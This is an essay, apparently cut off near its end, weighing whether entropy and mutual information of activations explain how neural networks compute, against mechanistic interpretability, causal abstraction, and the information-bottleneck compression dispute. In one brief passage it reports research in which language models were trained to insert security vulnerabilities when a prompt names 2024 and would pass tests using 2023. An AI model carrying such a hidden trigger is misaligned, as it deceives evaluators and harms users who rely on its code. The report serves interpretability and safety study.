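# Whether information-theoretic measures of activations can explain how a neural network computes

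## Activations, entropy and mechanisms

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines those steps by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Engineers can print every weight, but they mostly cannot explain how the program works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

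Researchers study how neural networks compute in two ways. One uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. Researchers record the numbers inside a network over many inputs, then measure how much those numbers vary and how much information they share with the input or the right answer. In the other approach, mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the components that do a particular job, work out what each one computes, and alter them to see whether the output changes as expected. Researchers disagree about whether information-theoretic statistics can explain how a network computes or only describe a computation that still needs explaining.

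### Inside a network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. For example, a ReLU neuron can compute logical AND on two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1. If both weights are 1 and the bias is −1, the sum is A + B − 1, so the activation is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

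A layer is a set of neurons, and its activation is the list, or vector, of their activations. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input, so if X is the network's input and T₁, T₂ and so on are the activations of successive layers, then T₁ = f₁(X), T₂ = f₂(T₁), and so on up to the output. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) experimented on small networks with twelve inputs, each 0 or 1, and up to seven hidden layers that narrow from twelve neurons to two.

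Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. It then keeps a running total, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

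Two kinds of component add to the stream. The first, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, consists of ordinary neurons and works on each position separately. The second, the attention head, moves information between positions. It computes a vector for each token, takes a weighted average of those vectors over the current token and the ones before it, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. The weights form the head's attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues emphasize that one set of matrices determines which tokens a head draws on, and a separate set determines what it carries over from them.

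A trained network is usually a fixed function, so the same input produces the same activations every time. (A chatbot's answers vary because the software picks each word at random from probabilities that the network has already computed.) The uncertainty in an activation therefore comes from the inputs. Every activation is a function of the input X, so if X follows some probability distribution, the activation has a distribution too. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, call such networks deterministic and contrast them with noisy ones, in which they add a small random number to the output of each hidden neuron.

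The entropy of a neuron's activation depends on the inputs as well as the network's weights. If A and B are independent fair coin flips, the AND neuron is active a quarter of the time. If it receives only pairs in which A is 0, its activation never varies and its entropy is zero, even though the weights haven't changed.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

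where the sum runs over the values X can take. It is the average uncertainty about X, in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The twelve binary inputs in Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiments form 4,096 equally likely patterns, which makes 12 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the same quantity is about 8.3 nats.) The activation of the AND neuron, which I will write as N, has an entropy of 0.81 bits under fair coin flips. That is less than 1, because a guess of 0 is right three times out of four.

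The conditional entropy is

H(X | Y) = Σ p(y) H(X | Y = y),

the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Suppose an observer sees N and wants to know A. When N is 1, A must be 1 and no uncertainty remains. When N is 0, A is 1 in one case out of three, which leaves 0.92 bits. Weighting the two situations by how often they occur gives H(A | N) = 0.69 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the two quantities:

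I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. For the neuron, I(A;N) = 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits. The measure is symmetric, so knowing A reduces the uncertainty about N by the same amount, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

The last of the definitions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same values:

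D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode values from P with a code designed for Q. If a language model gives two candidate words a probability of one half each, and a change to its internals shifts these to three quarters and one quarter, the divergence of the old distribution from the new one is 0.21 bits. In the other direction it is 0.19 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Barez and colleagues list comparing a model's outputs before and after an intervention among its common uses. Mutual information can also be defined this way, as I(X;Y) is the divergence of the joint distribution p(x,y) from the product p(x)p(y), which would describe X and Y if they were independent.

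Applying an invertible function to a layer's activations does not change their mutual information with any other variable, because the original activations can be recovered from the new ones. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby therefore treat two layers related by such a function as equivalent, even if their individual neurons encode entirely different features of the input.

Another property ties these quantities to the order of the layers. Suppose that Z depends on X only by way of Y. The data processing inequality then states that

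I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z).

In a network whose layers each depend only on the one before, this gives the chain H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …, so later layers cannot gain information about the input. The pair (A, B) carries 2 bits, and the AND neuron N keeps 0.81 bits. No layer that receives only N can distinguish the input (0, 1) from (1, 0).

The data processing inequality limits only how much information a layer can contain, not how the layer arranges it. A photograph's pixels contain at least as much information about whether it shows a cat as any later layer does, but a later layer may arrange that information so that a simple rule can extract the answer. In a transformer, the inequality applies to the residual stream at all positions taken together. The stream at a single position can still gain information about earlier words from attention heads.

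A small example shows how much these measures can depend on which variables a researcher groups together. Let A and B again be independent fair bits, and let Y be A XOR B, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree.

| A | B | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each of the three variables has an entropy of 1 bit. If A is 0, Y equals B, and if A is 1, Y is the opposite of B. Either way, Y is still a fair coin flip, so knowing A removes no uncertainty about Y and I(A;Y) = 0. By the same reasoning, I(B;Y) = 0. Someone who knows both bits knows Y for certain, so I(A,B;Y) = 1 bit. Information theorists use the term "synergy" for information that variables give only in combination.

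Yet Y depends on A, because flipping A while holding B fixed changes Y in all four rows of the table. A researcher who ranked variables by their individual mutual information with Y would put A at the bottom.

### Circuits and interventions

An intervention changes one variable to see what happens to another. In a neural network, a researcher sets, replaces or removes an activation or a weight and observes the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues include intervention in their definition of mechanistic analysis, which must engage with a model's internals and support claims about cause and effect. They give the example of an imaginary neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Recordings alone could establish this pattern, but before concluding that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue, they also want to see that manipulating it shifts the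 model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also work with "features", which are often directions in activation space that involve many neurons.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered very small transformers and found simple circuits in them. The simplest of these models with attention has one layer of attention heads and no MLP blocks. In this model, the score for each possible next token is a sum of terms. One term, the direct path, depends only on the current token and can reflect the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each head adds another term, which also depends on earlier tokens.

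Suppose the text is "She sat down at the piano and touched the", and one head gives "piano" a high attention weight at the final "the". The head carries information from the position of "piano" to the current position, where it raises the score of "keys". The circuit is the head together with the path from "piano" through the head to the output. If the direct path adds 2 to the score of "keys" and the head adds 3, the total is 5.

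This account predicts what interventions will do. If a researcher sets the head's output to zero (ablation), the score of "keys" should drop from 5 to 2. If the researcher instead runs the model on a sentence about a drum and replaces the head's output with its output from the piano sentence (activation patching), the score should rise to 5, even though the word "piano" doesn't appear in the drum sentence. Roughly, ablation tests whether the head is necessary for the behaviour, and patching tests whether its output is sufficient. The arithmetic is this simple only because the model has one layer. In a deeper network, removing a head also changes the inputs of every component after it.

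Elhage and colleagues limited their study to attention-only models with at most two layers, when GPT-3 already had 96, and wrote that they remained a very long way from fully reverse-engineering large models. Researchers have since applied the approach to larger models. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes two papers from Anthropic that trace chains of intermediate steps from a prompt to a response. In one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, used similar circuits to process the same prompt in three languages.

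If someone knew the exact entropy of every activation and every group of activations in a network, would they know how it computes? Information-theoretic researchers look for understanding at the level of whole layers or whole models. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby describe each layer by its mutual information with the input and with the desired output, and call the interpretation of a single neuron "practically meaningless". In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to large language models, and prefer to study an entire model rather than its individual circuits, heads or neurons. Mechanistic researchers try to identify a network's parts and what they do. Barez and colleagues find information measures highly useful for quantifying how a model encodes information, but add that they "do not directly establish causal mechanisms".

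## What counts as explaining a computation

Whether a list of entropies would explain a network depends on which question we ask about it. There are at least four such questions, and people often confuse them.

### Four questions about a network

A small network could compute the sum of three digits, a, b and c, using one hidden neuron that adds a and b and an output neuron that adds c to the result.

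| Question | Answer for the adding network | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What function does it compute? | The sum of three digits | Its outputs for many inputs |
| How does it compute that function? | It adds a and b first, then c | Its internals, and interventions on them |
| Why did training produce it? | Training rewarded correct sums, and the random starting weights happened to favour adding a and b first | The training data, objective and history |
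| How well will it do? | It will be right for any three digits | Tests on new inputs, or a theory that predicts errors |

An answer to one question often leaves the others open. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can produce identical outputs, one by using robust features of the input and the other by using brittle shortcuts. A high test score doesn't even establish what function a network computes. In an experiment they describe, researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Such a model would have appeared safe in tests that used only 2023 prompts.

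Someone can also know how a system works without knowing why it is that way. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta, 2014) quotes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Different hormones explain how the bodies of men and women come to differ, but a biologist might also want to know what the differences are for. In a trained network, "why" can mean what a structure is good for or what in the training process led to it.

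### The mechanistic standard

Much of the work on what makes a good answer to a "how" question comes from philosophers of biology and neuroscience. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that scientists in these fields explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, which is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce it. For example, the heart moves blood in one direction because its chambers contract in sequence and its valves open only one way. It would not pump if the same chambers and valves were arranged differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability is "mechanistic" in this sense.

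In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver turned the idea into a requirement for mathematical models. They held that in a successful explanatory model, the variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. Chirimuuta notes that, as worded, the requirement seems to apply to every variable. In a more lenient version that Kaplan published alone the same year, a model explains to the extent that it maps onto the mechanism.

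The formula y = a + b + c always gives the adding network's output, but it has no term for the hidden neuron, so it cannot explain how the network reaches that output. The two-line program S = a + b, y = S + c is a better explanation because S corresponds to the hidden neuron and each line corresponds to a set of connections.

Kaplan also holds that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. This standard suits neuroscience, where much of the detail is unknown, better than it suits artificial networks. Engineers already have the most detailed possible model of an artificial network, which is the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers understand each part of a neural network and still don't understand the system. A useful account has to leave out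 most of the detail, and researchers need a way to check that they have left out the right things.

The philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation should enable someone to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down wouldn't cause one, so the reading doesn't explain the storm. The air pressure does, because the weather would have been different if the pressure had been different.

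Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to show why this matters in practice. Researchers stuck a paper label that said "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the influential parts of an image would have picked out the label, but would not have explained why CLIP relied on it rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text. Knowing about these neurons makes it easy to explain the mistake and to predict what CLIP will do with other labels.

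### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes the mapping requirement and Woodward's test precise enough to compute. A simpler algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. In the adding example, the algorithm is the two-line program, and the proposed match for its variable S is the hidden neuron, whose activation I will call h.

Researchers usually test whether a network matches an algorithm with an interchange intervention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that they can use activation patching on the network, then check whether a matching swap in the algorithm has the same effect. Suppose the network is given (1, 2, 3), for which it normally outputs 6. A researcher replaces h with its value for the input (4, 5, 9), which is 4 + 5 = 9. The output neuron then adds c, which is still 3, and the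 network outputs 12. The matching swap in the algorithm sets S to 9 and leaves c at 3, which also gives 12.

A second network could compute the same sums with a hidden neuron that adds b and c and an output neuron that then adds a. Without interventions, its outputs would be identical to the first network's. After the same swap, however, h becomes 5 + 9 = 14 and the second network outputs 1 + 14 = 15. The program gives 12, so it does not correctly describe how the second network adds.

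In general, let M be the network, E the algorithm offered as an explanation, and τ a translation from the states of M to the states of E. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, state the condition for a deterministic algorithm as

E(do(ν)) = τ(M(do(μ))),

in slightly simplified notation. Here ν is any intervention on the algorithm, μ is any corresponding intervention on the network, and "do" means that the researcher sets the variables rather than waiting for them to take those values. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as intervening directly on the algorithm. The translation can be many-to-one. In a transistor circuit, for example, a whole range of voltages counts as a 1.

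A network may spread a single variable of the algorithm over several neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, also defines interchange interventions for such variables. A researcher uses a reversible function to translate the activations into new coordinates, then makes the swap in those coordinates.

Large networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, so researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. If every digit is equally likely, the program scores 100% on the first network and 6.7% on the second, where the two sums sometimes coincide by chance.

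An explanation can get a perfect score and still be wrong, because the measure checks only the output and the parts that the researcher has matched. Suppose the first network has an extra hidden neuron that computes a + b − 18, sets negative results to zero, and adds the result to the output. Two digits never add up to more than 18, so the neuron is always inactive and every swap succeeds. But for the input (10, 10, 0) the network would output 22. Méloux and colleagues guard against such cases by also putting random values into the parts that an explanation leaves out. If the output changes, those parts are relevant.

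They also measured how many interventions it takes to expose a wrong explanation. They built transformers that rank the numbers in a list, then proposed an explanation that fails only when the first number is the smallest. In a list of ℓ distinct numbers, this happens with probability 1/ℓ, and they needed roughly 2.5ℓ interventions to detect the error 95% of the time. The number of interventions needed depended mainly on how rare the error was, rather than on the size of the network. However, their method takes the proposed translation as given, so a researcher could invent one so elaborate that a bad explanation passes. Several different accounts of the same network may also pass.

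### Explanations without mechanisms

Chirimuuta accepts that mechanistic models explain how systems work, but denies that all explanation in computational neuroscience is mechanistic. She starts from a distinction that the neuroscientists Peter Dayan and Larry Abbott drew between descriptive models of what is there, mechanistic models of how it works, and interpretative models of why it is organised that way. With only descriptive and mechanistic models of the action potential, the electrical pulse that a neuron fires, neuroscientists would know what the pulse is and how a neuron generates it, but not that it is for transmitting information. Chirimuuta argues that they need information theory to understand why neurons fire in the patterns they do.

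Chirimuuta's main evidence comes from operations that recur in many parts of the brain. In one of them, normalisation, a circuit divides each neuron's response by the combined activity of a group of neurons. The neuroscientists Matteo Carandini and David Heeger call normalisation a canonical neural computation, and different circuits carry it out with different biological machinery. Chirimuuta argues that if many different mechanisms carry out the same operation, the details of any one mechanism do little to explain why the operation is so common.

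An efficient-coding explanation shows that the operation is a good way to transmit information with limited resources. Shawn Olsen, Vikas Bhandawat and Rachel Wilson studied normalisation in the part of the fruit fly's brain that processes smells. They started from the hypothesis that in an efficient code, each neuron uses its whole range of responses evenly and different neurons respond independently. In their simulation, which represented each neuron's response as a single number, normalisation made the responses less correlated, as it did in recordings from flies. The simulation contained almost no biological detail, but Chirimuuta holds that it needed no more to explain what normalisation is for.

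Chirimuuta thinks such explanations can also pass Woodward's test. She discusses the Gabor model of neurons in the visual cortex, which describes the pattern of light that a neuron responds to as a wave that fades out towards the edges. This shape is a good compromise for a cell that has to register both where a pattern is and how fine its stripes are. If the cell had to register only the location, a different shape would be better. This answers a "what if" question without altering any part of a neuron. In a later article, *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience* (2018), Chirimuuta argues that some efficient-coding explanations closely resemble non-causal explanations in physics and biology. The philosopher Lauren Ross makes a related argument that a mathematical model from another branch of neuroscience explains without fitting the mechanist framework.

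Mechanists still dispute this. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects the inference from canonical neural computations to a separate kind of explanation. Also, showing that a code would be optimal doesn't show that a brain uses it, which requires evidence about what the neurons do. I think this shows that efficient-coding explanations depend on some mechanistic evidence, but not that they reduce to it, because evidence that a circuit normalises its responses doesn't by itself show what the normalisation is good for.

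The efficient-coding approach is also harder to justify for artificial networks than for brains. Evolution could explain why a brain might economise, but engineers usually train a network to reduce its errors, not to save bits. The information bottleneck theory is one attempt to connect these two goals. It holds that a good representation keeps the information that predicts the target and discards the rest of the input. Whether training pushes networks towards such representations is an empirical question.

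Other philosophers tie explanation to compression or unification. Philip Kitcher held that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newton did for falling apples and orbiting planets. On Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it, someone understands a set of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. The equation of a pendulum compresses a long table of its positions in this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are sympathetic to this account but argue that understanding must involve more than compression, since a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original.

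Under a compression theory, explaining data requires a compressed description of it. Entropy, an information measure, is a limit on how far the data can be compressed, but someone who knows only that limit doesn't have the description. They couldn't reconstruct a pendulum's positions, or a network's activations, from the entropy.

### Marr's levels

In 1982, the vision neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing information-processing systems, which help classify these accounts. The computational level covers the goal of the computation and why it is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical machinery.

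Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a neural network's matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them at the implementation level, where they say researchers already know essentially everything. Mechanistic accounts belong mainly to the algorithmic level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that the intermediate steps of these accounts match the model's intermediate activations, which is a stricter standard than getting the outputs right. The two-line program meets this standard for the first adding network but not for the second.

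Efficient-coding explanations belong to the computational level because they concern why a way of representing things is appropriate. So a mechanistic account and an efficient-coding account of the same network can both be correct. Williams and colleagues defend a similar pluralism within mechanistic interpretability. They think the best way to divide up a network depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling its outputs or understanding how it generalises.

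An information measure belongs to a level of explanation only once someone attaches a claim to it. When the digits are random, the hidden neuron of the adding network has an entropy of 4.03 bits, which on its own is only a measurement. If someone showed that training favours neurons that keep exactly this much information, the figure would become part of a computational-level explanation.

### The argument against information measures

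The case against treating entropy as an explanation of how a network computes can now be stated in three steps:

1. To explain how a system computes is to say what its parts do and what would follow if they changed.
2. To give the entropy of a system's activations is to do neither.
3. Therefore, to give the entropy of a system's activations is not to explain how the system computes.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it concerns only how a network computes. Entropy might still help to explain why training produced the network or how well the network will perform.

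The two adding networks support premise 2. The hidden neuron has an entropy of 4.03 bits in both networks because a + b and b + c have the same distribution. We therefore cannot determine from the entropy which digits the neuron adds. The entropy also does not help predict the result of the swap, which was 12 in one network and 15 in the other.

People who think explanation is compression or unification reject premise 1, because they don't require an explanation to be about parts or causes. Researchers who doubt that anyone can understand a large system through its parts also reject it. Chirimuuta can accept premise 1, because it concerns how a network computes, and reject only the stronger claim that every explanation of a computation has to meet the same standard.

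Premise 2 is weaker than it looks if "entropy" stands for information measures in general. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat a whole layer as the part, and could say that its function is to discard a certain amount of information about the input. That answers the first half of the premise, though very coarsely. A researcher can also compute an information measure before and after an intervention, and the comparison then bears on what follows from a change. But the causal knowledge comes from the intervention, and the measure gives the size of its effect. I think premise 2 holds for observational measures, which researchers compute from recorded activations alone.

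Mechanistic researchers generally accept both premises. Barez and colleagues implicitly accept them when they write that information measures don't directly establish causal mechanisms. They place interpretability methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal, and consider the correlational ones useful for finding targets for interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give mutual information a similar supporting role, as one of three criteria that a pattern of activations must meet to represent a property.

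Méloux and colleagues write that information-theoretic criteria capture what information is present but not "how it is causally transformed". To test this, they assembled ten simulated systems, including a gas, a small transformer and a microprocessor, each with an accepted high-level explanation and deliberately broken alternatives, and checked whether more than thirty measures could tell the accepted explanations from the broken ones. Scores based on the information bottleneck often assigned high error even to correct explanations, because the scores depended on causally irrelevant details of the distributions. In six further tests of subtle failures, only their own causal measure, which includes the check on left-out parts, detected all six, while interchange intervention accuracy detected two.

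These results are not fully independent of the philosophical dispute, because the authors defined a valid explanation in causal terms. They also designed the six failures to be invisible in ordinary observations or to appear only under particular interventions, and they say they expected the other measures to miss these failures. The experiment is good evidence that information measures are a poor substitute for causal tests when a researcher wants a causal account, but it gives someone who rejects premise 1 no reason to change their mind.

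## Measuring entropy in a deterministic network

The hidden neuron of the adding network has an entropy of exactly 4.03 bits because its activations are whole numbers and many pairs of digits give the same one. In most trained networks, activations are long decimals that rarely coincide. To report a useful entropy for such a layer, a researcher must decide how close two activations have to be to count as the same. Different choices give different entropies, so the result might reflect the measuring procedure more than the network.

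### Constant or infinite information

Suppose a network receives one of N equally likely inputs, and each input produces a different activation vector T in some layer. Anyone who knows T exactly also knows the input, so H(X | T) = 0 and

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X | T) = log₂ N.

This formula doesn't include the weights, so the mutual information stays at log₂ N throughout training, as long as no two inputs produce exactly the same activations. With the 4,096 input patterns that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used, it is 12 bits, even in a layer of two neurons. Goldfeld and colleagues explain that this is possible in a narrow layer because a deterministic network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations.

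If the input is continuous, the mutual information is usually infinite. Suppose an activation is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each decimal digit adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and there are infinitely many digits. Since the input determines the activation, all of this is information about the input.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that the mutual information is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the input's distribution is at least partly continuous. Their theorem covers smooth, always increasing activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. It also covers the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero.

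The ordinary ReLU is an exception because it sends every negative sum to zero, so a ReLU layer can lose information. But if a layer has only finitely many possible activations, its information still changes only in jumps, when two inputs start or stop sharing an activation. Where the theorem applies, Amjad and Geiger advise against estimating the mutual information from data, because the true value is infinite and any finite estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the network.

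Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the information is finite in practice, but it is hardly more useful. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) measured small networks at full machine precision. The information stayed at 12 bits in most layers. It fell only in the last and smallest layers, near the end of training, when tanh activations were so close to their limits that they rounded to the same number.

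### Bins and scales

Researchers often get a more useful figure by dividing each neuron's range into intervals, called bins, and recording only the bin an activation falls into. In a deterministic network the input fixes the bin, so the information the bins carry about the input equals their entropy, I(X;Bin(T)) = H(Bin(T)).

Suppose four equally likely inputs give a neuron the activations 0.113, 0.128, 0.613 and 0.958. The entropy depends on the width of the bins, the first of which starts at zero.

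| Bin width | Activations that share a bin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.113 with 0.128, and 0.613 with 0.958 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.113 with 0.128 | 1.5 bits |
| 0.01 | None | 2 bits |

The entropy also depends on the position of the bins. If bins of width 0.5 have edges at 0.12 and 0.62 instead, 0.128 and 0.613 share a bin, the other two activations each have their own, and the entropy is 1.5 bits.

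The entropy can also change while the network still computes the same function. Suppose the neuron is a ReLU, and we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Its activations become 1.13, 1.28, 6.13 and 9.58, but every later neuron receives the same input as before, so the network gives the same output for every possible input. With a bin width of 0.5, however, the two largest activations now fall into different bins, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.5 bits.

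A researcher could avoid this by setting the bin width as a fraction of each neuron's range. They would still have to choose the fraction, and a single unusually large activation would widen all of that neuron's bins.

### The dispute over compression

These choices were at the centre of a dispute between 2017 and 2019 about the information bottleneck theory. In its mathematical form, the theory looks for a representation T that minimises

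I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where Y is the target and β sets how much input information is worth keeping for each bit about the target. In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed to study networks by plotting each layer's two mutual information values against each other, on what they called the information plane.

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained tanh networks to classify the 4,096 patterns into two classes and sorted each neuron's activations into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. They repeated the experiment with 50 random sets of starting weights. In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the target. In a second, much longer phase, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this phase compression and believed it was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting, which means learning accidental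 details of the training examples.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also proposed a cause. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples to estimate how to change each weight. Early in training, the estimates from different batches were mostly similar. After about 350 epochs, the differences between them were much larger than the average change, and the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this random motion erases details of the input that the task doesn't require.

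In "Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information", Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby pointed out that mutual information can't distinguish a simple deterministic rule from an essentially random one, and they recommended adding a little noise to fix this. For this reason, they made the rule that assigned the classes slightly random. But they did not add noise to the hidden layers, so the compression they reported depended on the 30 bins into which they sorted each neuron's output.

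In work first presented in 2018, Saxe and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins between the smallest and largest activations, the information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks that classified MNIST handwritten digits, although those results came from a single training run.

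In a model with one hidden neuron, the activation function determines how the measured entropy changes as the weight grows. The neuron computes tanh(wX), where X is drawn from a normal distribution. When the weight w is small, the activations are close to zero and occupy few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the entropy rises. When w is very large, nearly all activations are close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two outermost bins, so the entropy drops to about 1 bit. Training usually starts with small weights and increases them, so a tanh neuron tends to pass through all three stages. With a ReLU, half the activations are zero and the rest keep spreading out as w grows, so the entropy continues to rise.

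Saxe and colleagues also measured tanh networks with bins evenly spaced in the neuron's input rather than its output, which makes the bins much narrower near outputs of −1 and 1. Compression disappeared from most layers, although the type of network and the training procedure were the same. I think this is their strongest evidence against the original interpretation, because it shows that compression can depend on the bins alone.

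Their other experiments gave evidence against the proposed cause and benefit of compression. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the whole training set, which removes the randomness between batches. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted. Some linear networks generalised well without compressing.

An experiment by Saxe and colleagues partly supported the idea that learning involves discarding irrelevant information. They trained a linear network on 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, but its total information about the input showed no compression. This fall happened while the network was learning the task, rather than in a separate phase afterwards.

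Goldfeld and colleagues instead studied networks with noise present both during and after training. The noise makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. On MNIST, a little noise did not harm performance. Networks without noise made about 50 errors on the validation images, and those with noise of standard deviation 0.1 made about 51. The errors rose to 86 at 0.2 and to about 2,200 at 0.5.

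Goldfeld and colleagues illustrated what happens with a single tanh neuron and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs coincide and carry no information. As the weight grows, the outputs separate, and they would carry 2 bits if all four were perfectly distinguishable. Then the three outputs of the first class approach −1 and merge one after another, which would lower the information to 1.5 bits and finally to 0.81 bits. The calculated information dipped twice, as the second and third outputs merged with the first. But with larger noise, the three outputs were never distinguishable and the information only rose, so whether the same training compresses the input depends on the noise level.

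In a noisy version of the 2017 network, the information also rose when the activations spread out and fell when they clustered. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty that keeps tanh neurons away from their limits. The clusters and the compression both disappeared, and accuracy on new inputs was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. They took this as evidence that compression may not cause good generalisation. The evidence is modest because the difference is small and the penalty could have helped in other ways.

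Their results also complicate Saxe and colleagues' explanation. A noisy network with no nonlinear function compressed too, because it squeezed its activations into a few clusters in a smaller space. The levelling off of the tanh function at both ends is therefore one of several causes of clustering.

Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had measured clustering rather than a loss of mutual information, which is impossible in a deterministic tanh network except for a negligible set of weights. Binned entropy is high when activations spread across many bins and falls as they cluster into fewer bins.

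Binned entropy is a poor measure of clustering in large layers. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron in an ordinary MNIST network, but almost every image still had its own combination of bins in every layer, so the entropy stayed near its maximum throughout training. The later layers did cluster the images, with images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits.

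Later work did not re-establish a simple link between compression and generalisation. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues used a formula from statistical physics to study larger nonlinear networks whose weights could change only in restricted ways. They concluded that the relationship "remains elusive". According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), compression can come earlier or later in training, depending on the starting weights.

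### Three remedies

Researchers now have several alternatives to ordinary bins for measuring information in a deterministic network. They can add noise, compare the directions of activation vectors, or measure how many dimensions the activations occupy.

**Added noise.** It matters a great deal whether the noise is in the network or only in the analysis. Gabrié and colleagues ran their networks without noise and assumed it only when they calculated the information, a choice they call "inevitably somewhat arbitrary". Take an activation wX, where X has a bell-curve distribution with variance 1, and add noise with variance σ². The mutual information is

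I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²).

If σ = 1, the information is 0.5 bits when w = 1 and 3.33 bits when w = 10. Raising w from 1 to 10 and dividing the next weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Saxe and colleagues use a similar example to show that networks can generalise identically and still have very different measured information.

Noise added only for the analysis also violates the data processing inequality. If one layer computes X and the next computes 10X, the same formula gives the second layer more than six times as much information about the input. This can happen because the second layer of the real network receives X itself rather than the noisy version.

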